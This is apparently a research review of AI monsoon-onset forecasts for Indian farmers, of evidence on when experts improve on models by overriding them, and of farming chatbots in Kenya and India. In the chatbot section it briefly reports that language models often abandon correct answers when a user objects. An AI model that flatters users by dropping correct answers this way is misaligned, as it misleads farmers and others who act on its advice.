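The models predicted onset better when Masiwal and colleagues defined it by the shift in winds across the whole region instead of by local rain. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were three to four days smaller than those from using the average onset date, and most models still had skill at 16 to 30 days. A farmer can't observe winds on that scale from her land, so forecasting them is probably where a model can add most to what she knows.

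All the models that gave probabilities were overconfident, meaning the rains came less often than forecast, and none was best on every measure. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes NeuralGCM and AIFS, the two that India used, as the best at predicting the monsoon, but Masiwal and colleagues say they had too few seasons to rank the models. They ruled out the other four because FuXi-S2S couldn't run in real time, GraphCast had too little skill weeks ahead, FuXi sometimes predicted a summer with no monsoon onset, and GenCast, though it did well, needed about 100 times as much computing.

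These comparisons used the fixed average date. When Aitken and colleagues tested NeuralGCM against the updated record, its raw probabilities did worse than the record. After they corrected its overconfidence, it did better than the record one week ahead, or two weeks ahead under some definitions of onset, but not at longer ranges. Following their own rule, they therefore did not send a month-long forecast from an AI model alone.

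### Weighting each source by lead time

Farmers received a forecast that gave the probability of the rains starting in each of the next four weeks, or later. For each week, the team combined the updated record's probability with the wettest five days and the driest ten days that each AI model predicted. They compared the wet spells with the amount of rain that normally marks onset in that square.

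They then fitted a regression to past seasons, which chose the weight of each source separately for each week. In simplified form:

log(P(starts in week *j*) / P(starts after week 4)) = *aⱼ* + *bⱼ* × record + *cⱼ* × AIFS rain + *dⱼ* × NeuralGCM rain

The weights *b*, *c* and *d* can differ from week to week. AI models predict next week's rain fairly well, so their forecasts can get a large weight for that week. By the fourth week, the record can get more weight. The full version also includes the dry spells and terms that multiply the sources together. These terms keep the blend from becoming overconfident when two sources agree because they share the same information.

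The record also affects how much a forecast of rain should change the estimated chance of onset. Suppose a predicted wet spell multiplies the odds of onset by four, leaving aside everything else in the regression. The forecast would then raise the chance from the record's 5% to 17% in May, and from 42% to 74% in late June. Early rain is more likely to be followed by a dry spell, and the AI models can't forecast far enough ahead to predict whether one will follow.

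From 2000 to 2024, this blend did better than any average with fixed weights, even when the researchers chose the best fixed weights in hindsight. From 1965 to 1978, it did better on two of three measures. The full regression has about 150 coefficients and only 25 monsoons to learn from, so it could easily fit the quirks of those years. To guard against this, the researchers scored each year with a version fitted to the other years.

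### Results up to 2025

Besides the Brier score, Aitken and colleagues used the ranked probability score, which penalizes a forecast less for being off by one week than by three. They also measured how often the blend gave a higher probability to a week in which the rains started than to one in which they didn't. A forecast with no skill would do this 50% of the time, and the fixed record did so 81% of the time from 2000 to 2024.

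| Period | Gain over the fixed record, all lead times together | Compared with the updated record |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | Brier score 5–10% better, ranked score 20–25% better, 3–5 points more weeks in the right order | Better up to four weeks ahead, with a Brier score about 15% better at one week |
| 1965–1978 | Similar pattern, smaller gains | Better up to three weeks ahead |
| 2025 | Brier and ranked scores about 20% better, 20 points more weeks in the right order | Better on all three measures |

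Each test period has a weakness. The AI models were trained on weather from 2000 to 2018, so tests on those years may overstate their accuracy. Their training data didn't include 1965 to 1978, but few satellite measurements were available then to start a forecast from, and the team had used those years when choosing its models. The researchers think both problems are small.

The cleanest test is 2025, because the team publicly archived each forecast when it was made. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, but it had stalled by 29 May and didn't advance again for more than two weeks. The blend was about as accurate as in an ordinary year, while the fixed record did badly, so the 20% gain reflects the record's poor performance that year as much as the AI's good performance. The gain is also measured against the baseline that Aitken and colleagues consider too easy, and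 they don't give a figure for the harder one.

Even so, the forecast of the pause is impressive. Masiwal and colleagues show that both AI models, starting from the weather on 20 May, predicted heavy early rain in the south and then nearly three dry weeks over much of central India. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers received no other forecast of the pause. The record can't predict a pause in a particular year, and a farmer in Madhya Pradesh can't see the winds weakening over the Arabian Sea. Nobody seems to have recorded what farmers' own signs pointed to that May, so some of them may have expected the pause too.

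The scores also leave out many of the farmers who got messages. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message. In five more, one message went out one to three days after the rains started. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the India Meteorological Department, which defines the start of the rains differently, declared that the monsoon had reached at least half the square.

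Excluding these messages is reasonable when scoring the model, but not when judging the service. If the 38 million recipients were spread evenly, more than nine million lived in those seven squares. Every forecast they received assumed that the rains hadn't started, though they could see that it had rained. They couldn't be sure this was the true onset, because that depends on the next 30 days. But when a farmer reports that her field is already wet, an advisory system should stop forecasting as if it were dry.

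### Forecasting the rains that stop

Masiwal and colleagues explain that the programme also left out areas where dry spells often follow onset, and areas where the onset date varies a lot within one square. This probably made the forecasts more reliable, but it also excluded farmers whose first rains often fail, who need a warning more than farmers whose rains usually last.

In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven models directly on false onsets. They compared each model's forecasts with the historical chance of a false onset, calculated from 124 years of gauge data. They also adjusted what counted as a wet or dry spell for each model, because some models generally predict too much or too little rain.

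The models had some skill in central India. Their yes-or-no forecasts were good up to 10 days ahead and weaker from 11 to 30 days, and their accuracy varied widely between regions. Models that gave probabilities did better than forecasts based on historical frequencies at every range up to 30 days. In well-known false onsets, the winds briefly turn monsoon-like and then collapse. Models that reproduced this wind pattern tended to forecast the false onsets correctly, which suggests that their forecasts reflect a real cause rather than a coincidence.

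The forecasts were overconfident again, especially at high probabilities. If a model gives an 80% chance that the first rains will fail and they fail only 55% of the time, a farmer with irrigation might wait when she would have done better to plant. Like the onset forecasts, these forecasts need correcting before farmers receive them.

### The 2026 monsoon

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based forecasts of monsoon onset. Until then it had forecast an onset date for Kerala and tracked the monsoon's progress from there, according to the Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026). The new system produces probabilities every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. Most of these blocks are in areas that depend on rain, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches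 AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

At the launch, the minister Jitendra Singh said the model's error was about four days, Outlook Business reported. He didn't say how far ahead the forecast was made, and a four-day error would be excellent a month ahead but less impressive a week ahead. Having a separate forecast for each block also doesn't mean that the model can predict differences between neighbouring blocks.

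The season was hard to forecast. Saha and colleagues point out that the monsoon reached Kerala on 4 June, nine days after the department's forecast date. That was five days outside the stated margin of error and only the second miss in 21 years, according to the Asian Age's *IMD Misses Mark; amid El Nino Fears On Crops* (2026). The monsoon then stalled. In mid-June, Sangomla's *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (2026) reported that rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below in central India. The country had its fifth-driest June on record and then about a month's rain in one week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dry, wet, dry again* (2026).

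The department did much better with the season as a whole. It had forecast 90% of average rainfall, with a margin of error of about 4%. The season ended 12.6% below normal, the weakest since 2015 (Mithun, 2026, *Why this El Nino has hit India's monsoon so hard*). That was within the margin, but a farmer in central India couldn't have used a four-month total to decide whether to sow in the second week of June.

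None of this shows how well the AI onset forecasts performed. The Kerala date was a separate forecast, and nobody appears to have published scores for the block forecasts or for the 2026 version of the blend. Those scores would be useful because a long delay is a hard test. Each week that the rains don't start, the updated record tends to give a higher chance that they will start the following week, so in a long pause it will be wrong several times in a row. To do better, the AI models would have to give a lower probability during the pause. Aitken and colleagues planned to archive their 2026 forecasts as they had in 2025, so other researchers should be able to check whether the models did this.

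### Forecasts for other countries

The University of Chicago programme has five partner countries (Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria) and planned to add ten more in 2026 and 15 in 2027, according to SciDev.Net's *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025). It is also testing models on the rainy seasons and heatwaves of East and West Africa. Marcou (2026), in *The rains are coming*, describes plans to build African forecasts with local scientists and says the programme is training Indian scientists to run and evaluate the models themselves. These accounts of training and plans don't yet include forecast scores or changes in farmers' decisions.

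Few countries have 124 years of gauge data, so Aitken and colleagues rebuilt the updated record from fewer years of Indian data. The record became less accurate on its own, but its blend with the AI models lost little accuracy, perhaps because the models supplied some of the missing information. This result is encouraging, but the models may be worse at predicting the rains outside India, so a team working elsewhere would have to repeat the comparison before sending forecasts to farmers.

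### Soil, crops and local signs

Farmers helped define monsoon onset for the Indian forecasts. In focus groups, they generally said that they didn't count rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, even if no long dry spell followed. The researchers therefore changed their definition to ignore any rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala. Without that change, the forecasts could have accurately predicted rain that farmers don't use to decide when to plant.

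But local knowledge helped decide only what the blend would forecast. The probabilities come from gauges and weather models. They account for only one thing a farmer would observe, that the rains haven't started, and include no local signs or reports from fields. In principle, the team could add a sign to the regression as another source, with its own weight for each week, but they would need long records to set those weights, and most signs lack them.

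Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at the Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture in Hyderabad, told SciDev.Net that, in addition to rain, the messages should cover soil moisture, heat stress, the drying power of the air and how sensitive the crop is at its current stage. Saha and colleagues similarly call for tools that turn climate information into advice for individual fields.

The Chicago researchers don't seem to have answered Shanker directly. Their framework implies a partial answer, that the farmer can combine the chance of rain with what she knows about her own soil and crop. This works for soil moisture, because she can dig a hole to check it, and an average for a 200 km square could easily be wrong for her field. But she can't measure next week's heat. Forecasters could add that to the forecast without asking her anything, because the AI models already predict temperature.

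## When do practitioners in other fields improve on a model by overriding it?

Practitioners improve on a model mostly when they know a decisive fact that it lacks. Otherwise, overriding it tends to make predictions worse, even when experts do it. Farming researchers rarely record when a farmer overrode a forecast and what happened next, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals and courts.

### The broken leg

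In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the psychologists had but were more accurate in almost every study, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A later review covered 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them and people in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. The later review excluded weather forecasts, so it isn't direct evidence about predicting rain.

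Formulas often predict better than people partly because people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test scores, then built a formula for each clinician that weighted the scores as that clinician did. On new patients, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician, because it gave the same answer whenever the scores were the same. Similarly, if a farmer reads the same signs differently from one morning to the next, a written rule based on her own signs might forecast better than she does.

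Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A man goes to the cinema nearly every Friday, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in its data. Similarly, if hail flattened a farmer's seedlings last night, advice on when to fertilise them is useless, however good the forecast behind it.

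Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions, and so introduced more errors than they corrected.

Suppose a yes-or-no model is right 80% of the time and an expert overrules it in 15 cases. If she chooses those cases no better than chance, she will on average correct three mistakes and create 12 new ones. She improves on the model only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules.

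### Judges and radiologists

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation about a defendant but could override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to rely more on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

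These results are estimates, since nobody can observe what a defendant who stayed in jail would have done if released. But if practitioners differ this much, an advisory system that weights their judgments equally will give most of them too much weight and a few too little.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but on average the AI predictions didn't. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

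A farmer could double-count evidence in the same way. If she expects rain because the wind is off the sea, and a model then forecasts rain based largely on the same wind, their agreement is weaker evidence of rain than it seems.

### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in human judgement, while Klein studied experts he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about intuition, but Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions that have to hold before anyone should trust it:

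- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next.
- The person has had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

A person's confidence is poor evidence that either condition holds, because unskilled people can feel as sure as skilled ones. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a similar one. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting ordinary rain than hail. An adviser therefore has to consider what a farmer is judging as well as how experienced she is.

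Forecasting the next day's rain meets both conditions fairly well. Haloes and sea winds are physically connected to rain, and a farmer finds out within a day or so whether her forecast was right. She gets more than 100 chances to learn in a single rainy season. This fits the moderate skill researchers have measured in some places. But few farmers keep count, which may be why the signs they trust most aren't always the best predictors.

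Seasonal forecasting gives a farmer little chance to develop reliable judgment, because the signs are weak and the farmer sees only one result a year. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to have a large advantage when signs are weak, because a formula can detect a slight pattern and apply it consistently. A community may learn more than any one farmer, since farmers have watched the Pleiades for at least four centuries, but it would still need some way to remember failed forecasts.

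A farmer's judgement probably deserves the most trust when she is assessing soil. The soil doesn't change while she examines it, and she can dig into it or squeeze a handful. She soon finds out whether the plough sticks or the seed germinates. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that found expertise among soil judges, livestock judges and grain inspectors, but not among court judges or stockbrokers. A farmer is less likely to be good at judging things she can't see or feel, such as a contaminant.

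Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A farmer's feedback is usually less misleading, but it can be one-sided. If she always delays planting when the honey tree hasn't flowered, she never learns how seed planted earlier would have done.

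### A test for extra information

An expert can have useful information that a model lacks and still predict less accurately, because she may use the rest of the evidence badly. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether her judgement adds useful information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a better test, which checks whether the expert's judgements predict outcomes among cases the model can't tell apart.

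Write *X* for the information the model uses, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the expert's prediction. The expert adds nothing if

P(*Y* | *X*, *Ŷ*) = P(*Y* | *X*)

This has the same form as the second condition in Aitken and colleagues' Proposition 2, with the expert's prediction in place of the shared information.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, and a doctor can ask about them.

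The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients did. The table compares the doctors' decisions with what would have happened if the hospitals had admitted everyone above a certain score.

| Rule for admission | Share of all patients admitted | Of those who needed admission, share admitted | Of the others, share sent home | Correct decisions |
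|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want it, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need care. A cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison. Compared with the doctors, it misses about one more of every 100 patients who need admission, but sends home nine more of every 100 who don't. On these figures, the score is about as good as the doctors and arguably a little better.

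The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. For each pair, they checked how swapping the doctors' two decisions would change the number of correct ones. That number changes only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them needed admission. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping would help as often as it hurt.

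Swapping would have made the decisions worse in 42 of the 44 pairs in which it made a difference, and better in the other two. Luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the doctors about one time in 18 billion, so they clearly knew something that the score left out.

The test doesn't show how much the doctors knew. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs counted, partly because doctors admitted nearly everyone. Admission could also have affected the outcome, since a patient has to be in hospital to get urgent treatment there. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually chose the treatment, and that the study counted patients who went home and came back, which reduces this problem. Rain forecasts don't have this problem, because a farmer's prediction doesn't affect whether it rains.

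### Using an expert's answer without handing over the decision

A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), compared how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms spotted a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms diagnosed with a collapse, the radiologists could partly tell who had one and who didn't.

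The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106 real cases, making 41 mistakes in total. The third radiologist also made 41 and the second made 51, compared with the algorithms' 42. So if both kinds of mistake matter equally, letting the radiologists overrule the algorithms would have barely reduced the number of mistakes or would have increased it, even though the radiologists had useful information about these patients.

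It is also unclear how much information the three radiologists added. The correct diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the three could have scored well partly by sharing their colleagues' habits. But they saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who had also examined the patient might have added more.

Alur and colleagues suggest using the expert's answer to adjust the prediction instead of replacing it. Suppose a weather model gives a 40% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 40 of them. A farmer predicts rain on 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 24 of those. It also rains on 16 of the 60 days when she predicts dry weather. The chance of rain is therefore 60% when she expects it and 27% when she doesn't. An adviser could use her forecast in three ways:

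| What the adviser sends | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model's 40% every day | 0.24 |
| The farmer's forecast, as 100% or 0% | 0.32 |
| 60% when she expects rain, 27% when she doesn't | 0.21 |

Full deference makes the forecast worse than ignoring her, but adjusting the probability makes it better than either. Alur and colleagues prove that within a group of cases the model can't tell apart, the best adjustment of this kind lowers the average squared error by at least

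4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)²

apart from a small allowance for groups that aren't perfectly uniform. The covariance measures how strongly her forecasts and the rain go together. Here it is 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, which guarantees an improvement of about 0.026. If her forecasts had no connection with the rain on these days, the covariance would be zero and the adjustment would give them no weight.

Nobody seems to have run this test on farmers. The trials of the DROP app in northern Ghana recorded farmers' forecasts, the model's forecasts and the measured rain, so Sutanto and colleagues may already have the data for it. However, a single season would leave few days in each group.

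### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

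The results also depended on whether people or AI did better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake reviews in which AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than AI alone. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a task well are probably better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

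The simple hybrid forecast in northern Ghana looks similar to the fake-review case, since it scored below the scientific forecast alone. The machine-learning hybrid did better than both its sources, but nobody had to decide on the day which source to believe.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since, so the average loss may be different now. The finding that results depend on the relative skill of the person and the AI should hold for longer. It suggests that as AI gets better at a task, overrides will more often do harm unless the person has information that the AI still lacks. A farmer's report of what happened in the field last night would therefore be more valuable than the farmer's opinion on whether it will rain tomorrow.

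### The wrong soil in Cumbria

Practitioners may also have good reason to object to a model that scientists built for somewhere else. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto British hills. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of North Wales and Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks.

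They chose that number because lambs get rid of caesium quickly. The concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). Cumbrian samples in May had contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. On clean grass, a lamb at 1,500 would fall below the limit in about a week, and to around 450 in three weeks.

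But the new grass was contaminated, because the hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile. Roots kept taking it up and lambs kept eating it. The scientists had assumed that caesium would bind to the soil, as it does in the lowland clay they had studied. In July the government extended the three-week ban indefinitely. The restrictions affected about 9,000 farms across the UK, and the last of them ended in June 2012, 26 years after the ban began.

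To correct the prediction, somebody had to combine the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge with a specialist's, although the sociologist Brian Wynne's account, based on interviews with the farmers, is often cited as a case of local knowledge defeating science. The farmers knew their land and their sheep, and any of them could have said that the ground wasn't clay. But there's no sign that they knew why this mattered, because that required knowing how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists apparently did know, and they told Wynne that they had warned the government and officials had ignored them (*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, 1992).

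The farmers needed no such help with sheep. Scientists planned to fence sheep into hillside plots to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would keep caesium out of the grass. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". These judgements easily meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the farmers had watched sheep graze those hills for decades.

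The farmers had less basis for their views on where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nuclear plant on the nearby coast. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed clearly to Chernobyl. Wynne reports that the scientists later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including old weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the plant. So the farmers were partly right, and the scientists had been too sure. But the farmers also relied on arguments they couldn't check from their years of grazing sheep, such as that the hot spots lay where steam from the plant's cooling towers met the hills.

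The official scientists lost much of their credibility by sounding certain and then not admitting their mistake. According to Nisbet, farmers came to trust researchers from a local institute who spoke plainly and were open about what they didn't know. The authorities also began measuring live sheep on the farms instead of relying on a prediction. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results. In 1989 inspectors at slaughterhouses checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas, and none was over the limit.

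## What do farming chatbots do when the farmer disagrees?

The main evaluations of farming chatbots measure whether farmers like the answers, and sometimes whether the answers match an expert's, but not what happens when a farmer says an answer is wrong. Experiments on general-purpose language models suggest that a chatbot will often change its answer when a user objects, sometimes from right to wrong.

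### From a question to an answer

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a programme funded by the Gates Foundation, produced five farming chatbots for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, one of which is now FarmerChat. All five work in roughly the same way. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical phone call, in which a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rains, asks in Swahili when to plant.

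1. One model turns her speech into text, and another translates the text into English.
2. The system classifies the question as one about beans that needs weather information, and fetches a forecast from an outside provider.
3. It searches a library of farming documents for planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya.
4. A language model, which generates text after training on a huge amount of it, writes an answer using the question, the forecast and the passages from the library.
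5. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it out, five to eight seconds after she asked.

The farmer calls because of the late rain but doesn't mention it in her question. The system receives the weather forecast, but it has no information that her soil is still dry unless she says so or it asks her. Collis and colleagues list asking users questions as a skill language models still needed to improve.

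*AgroAskAI* (Cantonjos and Biswas, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot that checks each message for what the user wants, where and when, and asks for whatever is missing. Across 20 test questions, 13 of its answers explained how to carry out a water-saving method, while none of ChatGPT's did. Its answers were more detailed, but not necessarily right for the farm, since knowing the place and date isn't enough to know that last night's rain missed the field.

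Sensors can also provide that information. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot connected to sensors in the field. In one message, it warned a farmer that soil moisture had dropped to 30%, that no rain was due for five days and that the cotton needed water by the next evening. Farmers used the chatbot almost daily for 15 days, although most had stopped looking at a dashboard by its second week. This doesn't show that they irrigated better, but the advice was at least based on readings from their own soil.

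Even when a farmer describes what she sees, the system may get her words wrong. Collis and colleagues found that one Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" was transcribed as the word for mosquitoes, so the system looked up the wrong subject. Translation models also translated some spellings of the word for paddy rice as "money". Results were much worse for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language without a standard spelling.

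Digital Green has tested a different design for FarmerChat that doesn't use the library search. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained language models on expert-approved facts, such as applying 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. One model lists the relevant facts, and a second turns them into friendly advice without changing the farming content. This stops the second model from altering a correct dose. But if the first model doesn't account for a farmer's remark that her field is flooded, the second isn't supposed to correct the advice.

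### Adding an extension officer

In Pezego, a pest-advice app tested in Ghana, an extension officer (a government farm adviser) reviews the AI's draft and can edit it before it reaches the farmer. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes the template that the language model fills in. The template has fields for the pest and its numbers, the crop and its growth stage, the weather, the district and the official pesticide rules, but none for what the farmer thinks is wrong or has already tried.

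The template also forbids the model from recommending any chemical that the official documents don't list. Ignoring a farmer's objection is good design here, because a farmer shouldn't be able to talk the app into recommending a banned pesticide.

To save time, Pezego reuses answers that officers have already approved. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The system then scores how similar the new case is to the old one:

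score = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × similarity of the damage descriptions

The system reuses an old answer if the match score, which weights location at 0.6 and description similarity at 0.4, is at least 0.83. When the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575 out of 1. A farmer who reports something odd about the damage could therefore get the advice written for a neighbour with an ordinary case. In a simulation, 739 of 1,240 questions got a reused answer. The published design doesn't make clear whether an officer checks reused answers again.

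Officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions and made substantial changes to 19 of them (14%). In 16 of the 19, they corrected or added details about pesticides, such as locally sold brands or the exact dilution. These changes added useful local knowledge, but it came from officers rather than farmers. The reports came from the officers' own training, so the exercise didn't show what officers do when a farmer objects.

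Li and colleagues found that 14 of 30 officers surveyed (47%) agreed that they had noticed cases in which the AI was wrong. They misreport this as officers noticing mistakes in nearly half of cases. An officer who had seen two mistakes in 100 drafts could have agreed.

The team also surveyed 36 farmers, and 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. But 33 said they trusted the app's recommendations anyway, and nobody compared checked advice with unchecked advice. The most promising feature for a farmer who disagrees may be the button that calls the officer. However, each officer supports almost 1,500 farmers on average, so they can't have many long conversations.

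### What satisfied users can't tell us

The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers about the AIEP chatbots. Collis and colleagues report that these farmers were more willing to recommend the chatbots than farmers usually are to recommend digital services. But 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. A farmer who can't follow an answer will also struggle to notice that it doesn't fit her field.

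The same company interviewed 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya for 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Among those who answered each question, 82% found the recommendations very trustworthy, and 78% said the advice had given them a much better season. Half of the users interviewed had been to a university or polytechnic, so the group wasn't typical of smallholders.

Users' confidence also had surprisingly little to do with whether they followed the advice. Of those who had applied all of it, 85% felt much more confident about their farming decisions, compared with 79% of those who had applied none.

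60 Decibels then compared what farmers did with what FarmerChat had recommended. Among 282 farmers who described an action, 39% had followed the recommendation fully, 41% partly and 20% not at all. The chatbot advised one farmer to raise black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticide instead.

The 20% is about 56 people, some of whom may have disagreed with the chatbot for good reasons. Others may have misunderstood it, remembered the wrong conversation or been unable to get what it recommended. The comparison can't separate these groups or show whether a farmer was right to ignore the advice.

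Few users openly rejected the advice. Of the 137 who hadn't applied any of it in the past month, 4% called it irrelevant and 1% inaccurate, while 71% said they planned to use it later. So few complaints could mean that the advice was good or that these farmers couldn't recognize bad advice.

In August 2026, a farmer in Chuzhou, China, killed about 25 acres of sesame with a herbicide his chatbot had recommended, according to TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report. He had distrusted the chatbot at first but changed his mind after it proved helpful. When he asked why the sesame had died, the chatbot explained that the herbicide kills broadleaf plants and that sesame is one. If he had questioned the recommendation before spraying, he might have got that explanation in time.

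Reports on India's government chatbots also cover access more than accuracy. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes faster and simpler advice in local languages, on subjects from pests to government support. The agriculture ministry's count of millions of questions doesn't show how many answers were right.

### Correct answers and better harvests

Singh and colleagues come closer to measuring accuracy. They broke experts' answers to questions from farmers in Bihar into separate facts, then checked how many of those facts appeared in a model's answer. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, included 26% of them before the extra training and 50% after it, but the share of its statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64% to 53%. The unmatched statements may still have been correct, because the experts may have left out some good advice.

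Direct contradictions are more worrying than omissions. On 200 pesticide questions, the trained system contradicted the experts 1.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for untrained models. This is weak evidence of an improvement because the difference is between about three contradictions and six.

Correct advice does not always improve a harvest, but in a farm management competition in Nebraska, a plot run on ChatGPT-4o's decisions finished in the top third, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* This result comes from only one plot, and the researchers gave the model data on soil, weather and past results, which a smallholder's chatbot seldom has.

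Several randomised trials should provide better evidence, but they are still running. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get the app. The trial is due to end in March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry) describes another trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, which runs until the end of 2027.

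*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, covers 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria. Its outcomes include trust, farmers' sense of control and yields. All the farmers can use the AI adviser, so the trial seems designed to compare ways of presenting advice rather than to measure the value of having an adviser.

The Kenyan trial will measure yields, income, and how many farmers adopt the recommended practices. Adoption is a reasonable measure if the recommendations suit the farms. If they don't, a farmer's correct decision to ignore them will look like a failure of the app until the harvest comes in.

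### Standard advice on the wrong field

A farming chatbot can be wrong about a field because its library contains little about similar fields. Each AIEP team gathered dozens of documents, in some cases more than 100, mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes, governments and international organisations. Most of the good material was in English. Collis and colleagues point out that translating this material doesn't help if it leaves out important local crops or isn't practical in the region.

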